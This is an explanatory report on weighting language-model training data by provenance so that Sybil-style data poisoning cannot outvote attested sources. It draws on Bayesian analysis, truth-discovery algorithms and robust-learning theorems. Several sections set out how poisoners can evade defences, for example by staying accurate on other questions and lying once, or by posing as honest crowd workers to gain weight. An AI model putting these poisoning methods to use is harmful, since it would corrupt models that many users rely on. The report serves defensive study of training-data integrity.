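# Weighting training data by provenance when sources conflict

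## What the proposal says, and the terms it needs

Provenance weighting is a proposed way of preparing the data used to train large language models, which learn to write and answer questions by predicting text. An item's provenance is a record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. When sources contradict one another, developers would keep the disagreement if they can verify the sources' origin, and would give the sources less weight if they can't. Such disagreements are often real, as when historians dispute dates or laboratories report different measurements. But one person can also manufacture a contradiction by publishing the same false claim under many names, so that a model trained on the result repeats it. Security researchers call this data poisoning, a term that covers any placing or altering of training data to change a model's behaviour. They call one actor posing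 as many a Sybil attack.

### Five sources and two hundred pages

Suppose five sources report a flood's death toll. Three give figure A and two give figure B. All five are attested, meaning each has a valid digital signature over its provenance, an identifiable and accountable body that vouches for it, or both. Another 200 web pages give B but are unattested, meaning they have neither. These pages may be accurate, mistaken or hostile.

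All else being equal, a language model learns to give each answer a probability close to that answer's share of the training text. A model trained on the five attested sources alone would give A a probability of about 60%, compared with about 1.5% if it were trained on all 205 items.

A language model may learn to favor the truth over random errors, but a consistent falsehood seems harder for it to weed out. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical problems that appeared with both a correct and a wrong solution. When the wrong solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million parameters (its adjustable numbers) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, compared with the 50% that copying frequencies would give. When one consistent false rule produced the wrong solutions,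 the main experiments found no preference for the correct solution at any model size, though a variant with a different rule did show a small preference. The models instead favored the more common solution. When the false rule produced 60% of the text, they rated the false solution as more likely in 72% of pairs, and when it produced 80%, they did so in 90%.

If B is wrong, the 200 pages are more like the consistent rule than the random errors, because they all repeat one figure. The comparison is loose, since Krestnikov's rules governed thousands of problems and the pages concern a single fact. The work is also a single-author preprint, and its largest models have about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than commercial models.

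Repetition may also affect how a model treats sources. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) further trained an existing model on invented biographies that contradicted one another, some of them preceded by made-up newspaper names. The model came to favour newspapers whose claims matched the majority of the other texts, and it still favoured them on people for whom no claim had a majority. An attacker who added texts agreeing with the two B sources on many subjects might therefore make the model favour those sources more on questions the attacker never touched.

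Taking a vote among the five and training on the winner would discard the information that they disagree. Five accountable bodies looked at the same event and did not agree, so a good answer to a question about the death toll would give both figures. Training on A alone hides the disagreement, and so does training on all 205 items at full weight. Existing tools do not always distinguish a dispute among credible sources from a conflict caused by poor evidence. *ConflictScore* (2026), which measures how language models handle contradictory documents, treats every document alike, and its developers acknowledge that it cannot make this distinction.

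The 200 pages may come from 200 people who read a reliable report and repeated it, or from one person who registered some domains and had a model write 200 versions of a paragraph. The text alone may not show which, and even in the first case the pages may all go back to one report. *Distance from the Truth* (2026), a paper on how payment firms vet merchants, draws on earlier work on conflicting sources for the principle that sources that copy each other do not count as independent support. This principle also applies to the attested sources. If two of the three A sources reprinted one news agency's report, the independent sources would be split two against two.

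### The rule

The proposal has two parts.

1. Keep verified disagreement, which is contradiction between attested sources that are independent of one another. The developer does not pick a winner.
2. Discount unattested sources where they contradict attested ones.

Discounting here means down-weighting: reducing an item's influence on training without necessarily removing it. In ordinary training the developer minimises the sum of the model's errors over all items. With weights, that sum becomes

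$$L = \sum_i w_i \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's error on item $i$ and $w_i$ is that item's training weight. A weight of 1 is ordinary treatment and a weight of 0 is deletion. At 0.01, the 200 pages together count as much as two ordinary sources. A fixed weight leaves the attacker an obvious reply, which is to publish more pages, so a developer might add an occupancy cap: a limit on the total share that unattested items may hold among the items bearing on one claim.

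The proposal needs a precise definition of "contradict". The 200 pages in the example agree with two attested sources and contradict three. If agreement with any attested source spared them the discount, the attack would succeed, because an attacker would only have to find one attested source on the desired side and amplify it. To prevent this, contradiction with any attested source must trigger the discount. Pages saying A would then lose weight too, since they contradict the two B sources, and the developer would never have to judge which figure is right.

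The proposal is narrower than the general quality filtering that developers already do. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, describes web text "curated and filtered for quality and safety". A quality filter can score a page on its own, for example by its spelling or the kind of site it sits on. RAND's guidance page *Data Provenance* lists citation counts and institutional affiliation among the signals for scoring a source, and scores based on these signals rank obscure sources lower on every subject. Under the proposal, an unattested page about a village dialect keeps its full weight as long as no attested source contradicts it. The drawback is that a false claim also keeps its full weight if no attested source has covered its subject.

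### Hashes, signatures and the bodies behind them

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a different hash. A hash alone does not identify the file's source, and whoever replaces a file on a website can usually replace the hash posted beside it. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) noted that training datasets rarely came with anything stronger than a hash.

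To create a digital signature, a publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, which it keeps, and releases a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but not who the holder is.

A certificate links a public key to an identified holder and carries the signature of a certificate authority, an organization that checks such identities. A higher authority may have certified that one, so a verifier follows the chain upwards until it reaches an authority on a list it already accepts. Web browsers check websites in the same way. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025) maintains such a list for its own format, the C2PA manifest or Content Credential, which is a signed provenance record for images, video, audio and documents.

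A trusted timestamp is a statement, signed by a separate authority, that a file existed at a given moment. Without one, a C2PA manifest stops being valid when its certificate expires, which is a problem for a training corpus that may hold decades of material.

Institutional attestation is a statement by an identifiable, accountable body that a source or record is what it is said to be, as when a national archive confirms that a scan shows the gazette printed in 1931. It need not involve cryptography. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026), a conceptual paper, contrasts the ways cryptographic attestation fails, such as stolen keys and faulty software, with institutional failures such as corruption, capture and incompetence. It argues that a corrupt institution with perfect signatures is the more dangerous case because the signatures reassure people. This is a judgement, not a finding, but it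 is a fair warning against treating "attested" as a single grade of trust.

All of these checks have to happen outside the text. A famous newspaper's name at the top of a page is only a claim about where the page came from. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes claimed provenance from authenticated provenance, which is established by means the writer does not control, such as a tag that depends on a secret key. It argues that if a system judges the origin of the messages a model reads in use only from text an attacker can write, the attacker can claim a favoured origin and gain whatever extra trust the system gives it. The same reasoning applies to training. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the newspaper names were plain words at the start of a sentence, which anyone could have typed.

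### Where data enters

A training signal is anything a developer uses to update a model, and web pages are only one kind. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the main stages in its notice on model training.

- **Pretraining** comes first. The model learns language and basic facts from a huge body of text. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), including text from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The five-against-200 example belongs here.
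- **Fine-tuning** uses a smaller set of examples of good answers. Staff or contractors often write them, so the developer can know who produced each one.
- **Preference labels** are people's judgements about which of several answers is better. A contradiction at this stage is two raters choosing differently.
- **User feedback** comes from people who use the product. Anthropic trains on conversations that users submit as feedback or agree to share.

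The rule is easier to apply to contractors' ratings than to user feedback. A developer can attest its own contractors by keeping proper records, and disagreement between two known raters is verified disagreement in the full sense if they worked independently. User feedback is closer to the open web, because one person may be able to open many accounts.

### Unaltered, identified, true

People often merge three properties that need separate checks: that an item is unaltered, that a particular party issued it, and that it is true. A signed hash shows whether anyone has changed the item since it was signed, and a certificate or institutional attestation identifies the issuer. Neither shows whether the item is true. In the example, all five attested sources can pass both checks, but A and B cannot both be the death toll, so at least two of the five are wrong.

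C2PA's explanation of Content Credentials says that they do not offer a value judgement on whether provenance data is "true". A successful check means that the record is well formed, free from tampering, and signed by someone on a known trust list. *Distance from the Truth* adds that such mechanisms cannot keep an old fact current. For example, a death toll that a ministry signed two days after the flood stays validly signed after the ministry has revised it. Stokes and colleagues write more loosely that authenticating a system's components "ensures the veracity of the final results". Their method ensures only that nobody has tampered with the components since their creators signed them, so a dataset that was already false when it was signed would pass.

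So provenance cannot tell a developer which figure to believe. Its use is in counting: it limits how many voices one actor can have.

### The attacker

The attacker can publish anything, in any quantity, and can create as many websites, accounts and pen names as time and money allow, but cannot forge a signature or enter the training pipeline (the developer's systems for collecting, storing and processing data).

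Stokes and colleagues wanted to stop insiders and eavesdroppers from changing a finished dataset, and they assumed that certificates, hashing and their own servers were secure. This report considers a different attacker, who publishes a page that is hostile from the start and doesn't need to tamper with it later. A hash would only confirm that the poisoned page hadn't changed.

The proposal depends mostly on its assumption about signatures. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026), which deals with AI agents that act on evidence from several sources, states that its resistance to Sybil attacks reduces to authentication, meaning that the attacker must be unable to produce statements from parties it does not control. The paper also shows that authentication is not enough if the developer counts records, because one compromised authority can issue many original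 records, each with a separate and valid history, and so get many votes. Counting controlling parties instead fixes this. In the example, five certificates held by one company would count as one source, and the rule would have no disagreement to preserve.

This definition doesn't cover dangers such as stolen keys, bribed institutions and dishonest employees of the developer. It also doesn't cover an attacker who legitimately obtains 200 certificates under 200 company names, unless someone traces the common owner. The rule offers little protection if attested identities are easy to acquire.

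### What developers have disclosed

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes such a rule in its main public accounts of training. OpenAI lists quality filtering, deduplication (the removal of repeated text) and safety filtering for GPT-6 Astra, and it entered "N/A" where the European form invites further information about data processing. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* says only that the company uses "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy. Anthropic's notice mentions deduplication but not weighting by origin. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's Claude 4 documentation as saying that it conducts "diligence" on training data, without details of what this involves.

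The lack of any mention of a provenance rule in these documents is weak evidence that the companies don't use one, because the documents reveal little about any part of data processing. According to the legal database ETO AGORA, the California law behind OpenAI's summary requires developers to say whether they cleaned, processed or modified their datasets and for what purpose. The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that neither company's California disclosure names specific datasets. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* looked at European summaries and found no provider that named the particular websites it crawls. Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral may also differ from the two companies discussed here.

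The closest known practice became public by accident. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* described a spreadsheet, apparently made by the data-labelling contractor Surge AI, that listed which websites gig workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude. Such a list sorts sources by name before anyone has compared their claims, and it applies whether or not the sources conflict.

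## The probability argument for discounting unattested reports

Two hundred web pages that agree on the flood's death toll would be strong evidence if 200 people had each checked it for themselves. The case for discounting the pages depends on how strongly their agreement supports the figure when nobody knows who wrote them. A short calculation with the flood example estimates this.

### Adding up independent reports

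Suppose that A and B are the only possible figures and are equally likely before anyone reads a source. A source's accuracy, $p$, is the probability that it reports the true figure, so it reports A with probability $p$ if A is true and $1-p$ if B is true. By Bayes' rule, a report of A multiplies the odds in favour of A by the likelihood ratio, $p/(1-p)$.

Reports are independent when, given the true figure, knowing one source's report would not help anyone predict another's. The likelihood ratios of independent reports multiply, so their logarithms add:

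$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \sum_{i\ \text{says A}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{j\ \text{says B}} \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

The unit is the nat, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

If the attested sources have an accuracy of 0.8, each report contributes ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Two of the three A reports cancel the two B reports, and the remaining one gives odds of 4 to 1, so P(A) = 0.80.

If the unattested pages have an accuracy of 0.55, slightly better than a coin toss, each contributes only 0.20 nats for B. But a developer who treats all 200 as independent adds about 40 nats, and P(A) falls to about $10^{-17}$. A developer who treats them as one report gets a P(A) of about 0.77.

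The assumption to question is that the pages are independent, because assuming a lower accuracy for each page does not help much. Even with an accuracy of 0.51, the 200 pages add 8 nats of evidence for B and reduce P(A) to about 0.001.

### Allowing for a single author

Suppose there is a probability $c$ that one actor wrote the whole batch and made every page say B, whichever figure is true. Otherwise the pages are independent. For a batch of $n$ pages that all say B, the likelihood ratio in favour of B is

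$$\frac{(1-c)\,p^{n} + c}{(1-c)\,(1-p)^{n} + c}$$

With $n = 200$ and $p = 0.55$, the chance that independent pages would all say B is about $10^{-52}$ if B is true and smaller still if A is true. If $c$ is 0.01, it is far larger than either probability, so the ratio is practically 1 and P(A) returns to 0.80. Independent pages of this accuracy would have split roughly 110 to 90, so a single author explains their unanimity far better than 200 separate inquiries do.

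With the same $p$ and $c$, the likelihood ratio peaks at about 2.1 with five pages and falls to 1.2 with ten, so adding pages beyond five hurts the attacker. No number of unanimous pages would overturn the 4-to-1 odds from the attested sources.

This depends on $p$ being low. Some facts, such as the day an election took place, are so easy to get right that unanimity is unsurprising. If the pages had an accuracy of 0.99, the likelihood ratio for 200 of them would be about 14, enough to make B the more probable figure. But no number of pages, however accurate, can raise the ratio above $1/c$. A 1% chance of a single author therefore limits a unanimous batch to 100 to 1, or 4.6 nats, instead of the 40 nats from the naive sum.

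Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) showed the same effect in police line-ups in *Too good to be true*. They took error rates from an earlier experiment, where witnesses picked a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent one about 13% of the time. They then added a 1% chance that the line-up was biased, in which case witnesses would pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, confidence in the suspect's guilt began to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reached 95%. Even when only one line-up in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three.

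The words "whichever figure is true" matter because if people run campaigns more often for false figures than for true ones, a suspicious batch is evidence against its own claim. For example, suppose one actor floods the web with B in 2% of cases when B is false and 0.5% when it is true. The batch's likelihood ratio becomes 1 to 4, and P(A) rises to 0.94. Gunn and colleagues describe a similar variation, with a laboratory test for where a Roman pot was made. Some workshops used methods that made the test come back positive wherever the pot came from. If 80% of those pots were British, a long run of positive results would leave the probability of British origin at 80%, rather than the 50% in their main example. The proposed rule is more modest, since it reduces the weight of the pages without treating them as evidence for the other figure.

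### Why numbers cannot establish independence

A developer might try to establish that sources are independent without a certifying body. The developer could require each source to commit resources to take part, or let established sources vouch for new ones. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) examined both ideas for peer-to-peer networks, in which computers that have no prior information about one another share storage and work. These networks give the same task to several machines so that one malicious machine can't spoil it. The protection fails if those machines are really one machine using several names.

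One way to tell two machines apart is to demand work that a single machine could not do alone. Douceur proved that an attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can pass this test as ten participants. If the tests are run at different times, the attacker can reuse its resources for each one and pass as any number of participants.

Vouching has a similar problem. If the system accepts any newcomer that $q$ existing members vouch for, an attacker who controls $q$ members can add unlimited false members. Even an attacker with minimal resources can gain several identities if the honest members don't coordinate the timing of their tests.

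Douceur concluded that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different entity, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. Preventing them would require all participants to have nearly equal resources and to check all identities at the same time. The web doesn't meet these conditions. Sites appear over decades, a company can run many more than a private person can, and a page can cite another page by the same author.

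This is a severe problem for any method that decides by counting sources. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) states that in majority voting an attacker can "trivially generate sufficient Sybils to outnumber all honest voters".

An authority can be easy to overlook. Douceur notes that systems that identify machines by internet address or domain name rely on bodies such as ICANN, which coordinates those names. But while a domain registry prevents two owners from holding the same name, it doesn't stop one owner from holding 200 names.

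The proposal needs the second guarantee, which is harder to get. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that trusted certification is the only approach that could completely eliminate these attacks, provided the authority gives each entity exactly one identity. The survey adds that Douceur gives no method for ensuring this. His result therefore supports looking outside the text for evidence of independence, but it doesn't show that existing signatures and certificates supply that evidence.

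A list of trusted parties also concentrates the risk. In experiments reported in *Flow-based reputation* (2012), designating more users as trusted from the start made a reputation system more robust against Sybil accounts. A similar countermeasure against slander, where an attacker gives bad ratings to damage someone's reputation, failed completely if the attacker was on the trusted list.

### Learning reliability from the claims themselves

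Truth discovery is meant to work without such lists. It jointly estimates which claims are true and which sources are reliable, using only the sources' claims. It assumes that reliable sources make true claims and that true claims come from reliable sources, so an algorithm can start with a guess about either truth or reliability and use it to improve its estimate of the other.

TruthFinder, by Yin, Han and Yu, is an early example. It repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

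1. The confidence in a claim is the probability that at least one of its sources is right. If $t(w)$ is the trustworthiness of source $w$, this is $1 - \prod_w (1 - t(w))$, taken over the sources that make the claim.
2. The trustworthiness of a source is the average confidence in its claims.

In the flood example, three attested sources with a trustworthiness of 0.8 give A a confidence of 0.992. The two attested B sources alone would give B 0.96, and adding 200 pages at 0.55 brings this to almost exactly 1. In the next round, the trustworthiness of a page that makes no other claim rises from 0.55 to nearly 1, because it depends only on the confidence in B, which the pages themselves raised.

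TruthFinder's full algorithm includes a dampening factor to allow for copying, but applies the same factor to every source. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives a small example where this fails. Five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. One source is right about all five, while two others have copied, with some errors, from a source that is wrong about three. TruthFinder accepted everything from the copied source.

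### Detecting copies

Dong and colleagues looked for copying between sources by examining the mistakes they shared. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the truth but rarely make the same mistake independently.

Suppose sources are wrong 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Dong and colleagues used these settings on real data. Under their model, two independent sources give the same false answer with probability $0.2^2/100$, or 0.0004. For a copier and its original, the probability is about 0.16, so one shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 400. A shared true answer multiplies them by only 1.2.

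The algorithm then reduces the votes of likely copiers. If the estimated probability of copying is 1 for every pair of sources in a group, the first source gets a full vote, the next gets 0.2, the next 0.04, and so on. Two hundred such sources would get 1.25 votes in total. A likely copier keeps some weight because some of its answers may be independent.

Detecting copying and identifying false answers each depend on the other, so Dong and colleagues estimate both repeatedly, along with each source's accuracy. They stress that the algorithm has to allow for copying from the first round, since a much-copied source could otherwise dominate the vote and make its mistakes look true. For the five computer scientists, their full method found all the correct employers.

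They also tested it on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer-science books, checking the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote was right for 71% of them, and weighting by estimated accuracy alone raised this to 79%. Copy detection alone and TruthFinder each reached 83%, and combining copy detection with accuracy weighting reached 87%.

However, accuracy weighting can do harm without copy detection. In simulations where 80% of the sources were copiers, methods that estimated accuracy but ignored copying, including TruthFinder, did worse than a plain majority vote.

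### Exploiting the loop

An attacker can avoid copy detection by copying less consistently. Dong and colleagues simulated falsifiers who wanted to plant a false value among 25 ordinary sources, only five of which were independent. On unrelated questions, one falsifier led and the others repeated the leader's values with a fixed probability, otherwise answering at random.

| Leader's error rate on other questions | Share copied from the leader | Values to falsify | Falsifiers needed |
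|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1 | more than 1,000 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | about 500 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 6 |
| 0% | 80% | 1 | 4 |
| 0% | 80% | 5 | more than 700 |

The easiest attack in the table is to be right about everything else and lie once. A data poisoner who cares about a single fact can do exactly this. The weakness would be hard to remove without damaging the method, because the property that creates it also allows a few accurate sources to outvote many poor ones. The pages in the flood example are difficult for another reason. If each covers only the flood, any two of them share just one answer, so there is no wider pattern of mistakes to examine.

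Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, directly attacked the loop in systems that combine numerical ratings from many workers. One common algorithm takes a weighted average of the ratings for each item, gives more weight to workers whose ratings are close to the averages, and repeats.

The fake workers behaved like the honest majority on items where they had little chance of changing the result, which raised their reliability weights and gave them more influence on the other items. In one dataset, 38 workers had rated the emotion in 700 texts on a scale from −100 to 100. When fake workers made up 10% of the total, the average squared change in the targeted ratings was 93.69, or a typical shift of about 10 points. Honest workers were still the majority on every targeted item. In another test, with 20% fake workers, the fake workers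 ended up with higher reliability weights than the honest ones.

This attacker knew the algorithm and every honest rating, which Fang and colleagues regard as realistic where the ratings are public. An attacker who saw only some of the ratings did less damage. Fang and colleagues also proposed two defences that substantially reduced the errors. The first groups the workers on each item by their ratings, averages each group's ratings and takes the median of the averages. The second removes the workers with the most influence on the results, but the operator has to know how many workers are malicious.

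Weighting by provenance breaks the loop because a source becomes attested through checks outside the text, so it can't gain that status by agreeing with other pages. Copy detection can then still help find attested sources that rely on one another.

### When attested sources copy

If two of the three A sources reprinted one news agency's report, P(A) falls from 0.80 to 0.50. A signature doesn't reveal where a publisher got its figure unless the provenance record includes that. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) gives two examples of false information spreading across multiple sources, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

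Prominent sources are not necessarily more reliable. Among the 2,916 pairs of bookstores with at least ten books in common, Dong and colleagues found 508 that were probably dependent. They took a majority vote among only the ten stores that others seemed to copy most. These stores were much larger than average, but their vote was right for 58% of the books, compared with 71% when all stores were included.

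The accuracies in the flood example are also assumptions, and a developer would have to find out how accurate attested sources are on a given subject. If their accuracy were 0.55, three against two would give P(A) of only 0.55. And if the 200 pages were copies of one careful report with an accuracy of 0.9, counting them once would still bring P(A) down to 0.31. The argument about coordination justifies counting the pages as one report, but a developer would need separate evidence that unattested sources are less accurate to justify giving that report a low weight.

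### When unattested sources are independent

The opposite mistake is to discount people who looked for themselves. Suppose 200 unattested residents each made their own count, with an accuracy of 0.55. If B is true, about 110 will say B and 90 will say A. The margin of 20 gives 4 nats of evidence for B, enough to lower P(A) from 0.80 to 0.07. A developer who ignored the residents would still favour A, the wrong figure.

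But an attacker who expects developers to distrust unanimity can write 110 pages for B and 90 for A. The following table gives P(A) for both kinds of batch at different assumed chances of coordination. It combines each batch with the five attested sources and assumes that a coordinating actor would always produce exactly the batch shown.

| Chance of coordination, $c$ | All 200 pages say B | 110 say B, 90 say A |
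|---|---|---|
| 0 | about $10^{-17}$ | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Any plausible value of $c$ above zero gives the same answer for the unanimous batch, but the answer for the mixed batch depends almost entirely on $c$. Those pages deserve most of the weight that independent witnesses would have if $c$ is 0.001, and very little if it is 0.1.

The value of $c$ has to come from observing how often people run such campaigns, not from the calculation, and it probably varies a great deal by subject. Someone may well have a motive to fake the death toll of a flood blamed on a government, but few people have a reason to fake the flowering date of a common weed, so a mixed group of unattested pages about the weed may deserve much more weight than the rule would give it.

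## Learning theory and the choice of a weighting rule

The flood calculation needed an accuracy for each source and a probability that one actor wrote all 200 pages, but a developer rarely knows either. Learning theorists have studied what a learner can still guarantee when some of its data is arbitrary or comes from an opponent who knows the training method. Their results bear on how to set the weights.

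### A few trusted items among many doubtful ones

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) introduced the semi-verified model. A learner receives $n$ items. A fraction $\alpha$ of them are real, meaning independent draws from the target distribution $p^*$, and the rest can be anything. The real items are not marked. The learner also receives $k$ verified items, which someone has checked carefully and which certainly come from $p^*$.

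Without the verified items, the learner can't reliably find a good answer once $\alpha$ falls to one half. An opponent can make the fake half a copy of the real half with its average shifted, and nothing in the data then shows which half is real. But the learner can still produce a short list of candidates that contains at least one good answer, because bad items can bias an estimate a lot only if they look different from the real ones, and an algorithm can then separate them out. When a tenth of the data is real, 20 candidates are enough for estimating an average. The number of verified items needed to choose among $m$ candidates grows only with $\log m$.

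For a wider class of problems, Charikar and colleagues showed that the untrusted data narrows the search to a small region. The best model in that region has a loss that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times

$$\frac{S\,r}{\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

where $S$ measures how much the real items pull the model in different directions and $r$ is the size of the space of models. In some settings a single verified item is then enough to find a good model. The proof requires convex losses, which have no separate valleys for training to get stuck in. Even with a convex loss the bound can be useless: for linear classification, one of the simplest tasks in machine learning, it is no better than the loss from tossing a coin.

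Later work improved the accuracy for one standard task, estimating the mean of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in $d$ dimensions. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, proved that a learner can reach any chosen error $\varepsilon$ with a number of trusted items that doesn't depend on $d$. A learner using only trusted items would need a number proportional to $d$. In exchange, their method needs more untrusted data and computing time. If every unstated constant is 1, then for $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the method needs about 19,000 trusted items and a list of some $10^{83}$ candidates, so nobody could run it at that accuracy.

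A verified item comes from the distribution the learner wants, whereas an attested source only has an identified origin. At least two of the five flood reports are wrong, so the attested sources can't all be treated as verified items. The theorems fit better if the developer wants the model to learn what accountable bodies report. The model would then learn that these bodies are split three to two, with no guarantee about which figure is true. The 200 pages would help only if some known share of them were honest reports of the same kind.

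### Comparing each source with a reference set

A developer who knows which source each item came from can give every source its own weight. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, set these weights by comparing each source with a small trusted reference set. They measure the difference by the discrepancy,

$$d_i = \sup_h \left|\epsilon_i(h) - \epsilon_T(h)\right|$$

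where $\epsilon_i(h)$ is the expected loss of model $h$ on source $i$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ is its expected loss on the target distribution, from which the reference set comes. The supremum runs over all the models the learner could choose. A source therefore has a low discrepancy if every one of those models does about equally well on the source and on the target.

Let source $i$ have $m_i$ items and a weight $a_i$, with the weights adding up to 1. With high probability, the model $\hat h$ that minimises the weighted loss satisfies

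$$\epsilon_T(\hat h) \le \epsilon_T(h^*) + 4\sum_i a_i R_i + 2\sum_i a_i d_i + C\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{m_i}}$$

Here $h^*$ is the best available model, $R_i$ measures how easily the models can fit random noise on $m_i$ items, and $C$ depends on the largest possible loss and the confidence required. The theorem assumes that each source's items are drawn independently from that source's distribution.

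Konstantinov and Lampert expect the $R_i$ term to change little with the weights, so they leave it out and choose the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i a_i d_i + \lambda\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{a_i^2}{m_i}}$$

with $d_i$ estimated from the data. The sum favours sources that resemble the reference set, and the square root favours using as many items as possible. A very large $\lambda$ amounts to training on everything in proportion to its volume, while a $\lambda$ near zero puts all the weight on the closest source.

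Suppose there is a reference set of 100 items and one outside source of 10,000, with $\lambda = 1$. If the outside source has a discrepancy of 0.05, it gets about 93% of the weight. At 0.09 it gets about 79%, and at 0.1 or above it gets nothing. In this case, most of the drop happens between 0.09 and 0.1, so the rule is close to a sharp cutoff.

In tests with linear models, the method outperformed both training on everything and training on the reference set alone. But it gives little protection against a targeted lie. If one of a source's 10,000 items is false, that item can change the estimated discrepancy by at most 1/10,000 (for losses between 0 and 1), so the source keeps nearly all its weight and the model is still trained on the lie. A falsifier could exploit the same weakness in copy detection by being right about everything else. The reference set also has to cover the subject, since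 a set with nothing about the flood can't reveal a false death toll.

Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, found a similar switch when the learner knows, at least roughly, the probability $\rho_i$ that each item is corrupt. For estimating the mean of data that stays within a fixed range, the smallest achievable squared error is proportional, up to constant factors, to

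$$\min_t\left(\frac{1}{N(t)} + t^2\right)$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of items with $\rho_i \le t$. A learner can reach it by averaging the items below the best threshold and discarding the rest.

Under this formula, keeping unattested pages is sometimes better than discarding them. If five attested items each have a 5% chance of being corrupt, using them alone gives 0.2025. Adding 200 unattested pages improves on that as long as each page's chance of being corrupt is below about 44%, because an average of only five items is noisy. With 50 attested items, the limit falls to about 14%. The case for excluding unattested pages is therefore strongest when there are already many attested items.

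Chaudhuri and colleagues also derived weights that fall linearly to zero as $\rho_i$ rises. These weights have the same theoretical guarantee as the threshold and sometimes did better in small simulations. Both methods assume that each item is corrupted independently. That assumption fails when one author wrote 200 pages, because either all the pages are corrupt or none are.

### What the learner gains from knowing the source

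If an opponent controls a tenth of a training set and the data isn't divided by source, accurate learning can be impossible. Kearns and Li showed that when an opponent can alter each item with probability $\beta$, no algorithm can guarantee an error rate below $\beta/(1-\beta)$, which is about 11% here. More data doesn't help, because the amount the opponent controls grows in proportion.

The outcome changes if the opponent controls a tenth of the sources instead, and the learner knows which items share a source. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied $N$ sources with $m$ items each, where the opponent can rewrite a fraction $\beta$ of the sources after seeing all the data. Their method works as follows:

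1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Keep a source if it is close to at least half of the others.
3. Train on everything from the sources that remain.

As long as honest sources are in the majority, any source that passes must be close to at least one honest source, so it can't do much harm. If $k$ sources are honest, the error above the best possible is typically of order

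$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{km}} + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{m}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This shrinks to zero as each source supplies more items, even if the opponent keeps the same fraction of the sources.

Knowing which source supplied each item helps a learner even before anyone has judged any source to be reliable. Konstantinov and colleagues analysed a learner that merges all the sources before training and faces the same opponent, still confined to certain sources. For some distributions, that learner's error exceeds $\beta/(8(1-\beta))$ with a probability of more than 1 in 20, however much data it has. A learner that keeps a record of sources does better on the same data under the same attack, so its advantage comes from that record and not from a weaker opponent.

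On the open web, though, a Sybil attacker can always outnumber the honest sources. If each page in the flood example counts as a source, each B source agrees with 201 of the other 204, while each A source agrees with only two. The filter would remove all three A sources. Attestation could restore the honest majority by making new identities harder to create, as long as the developer counts the parties in control rather than the certificates.

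The number of items per source matters too. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee an error below $\beta/(8m)$, where $\beta$ is the fraction of corrupt sources and $m$ is the number of items per source. If a fifth of the sources are corrupt, this limit is 2.5% with one item per source and 0.0025% with a thousand. Adding more sources, such as one-page websites, doesn't lower it. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) deals with sources that each supply too little data to learn from alone, but it also assumes that an attacker controls only a limited fraction of them.

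The filter also assumes that honest sources all draw from the same distribution, so it treats honest disagreement as a sign of corruption. If it were applied to the five attested sources alone, it would keep the three A sources, each of which agrees with two of the other four, and remove the two B sources, which agree only with each other. The proposal is meant to prevent this. It can use this work's idea of tracking sources, but it needs a different way of using the record.

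### What a weighted loss learns

A weighted loss can keep the disagreement. Let $y_i$ be the answer that item $i$ gives to a question, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model gives to answer $y$. Language models train on the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual text, so with the weights $w_i$ the loss on this question is

$$L = -\sum_i w_i \log q(y_i) = -\sum_y W_y \log q(y)$$

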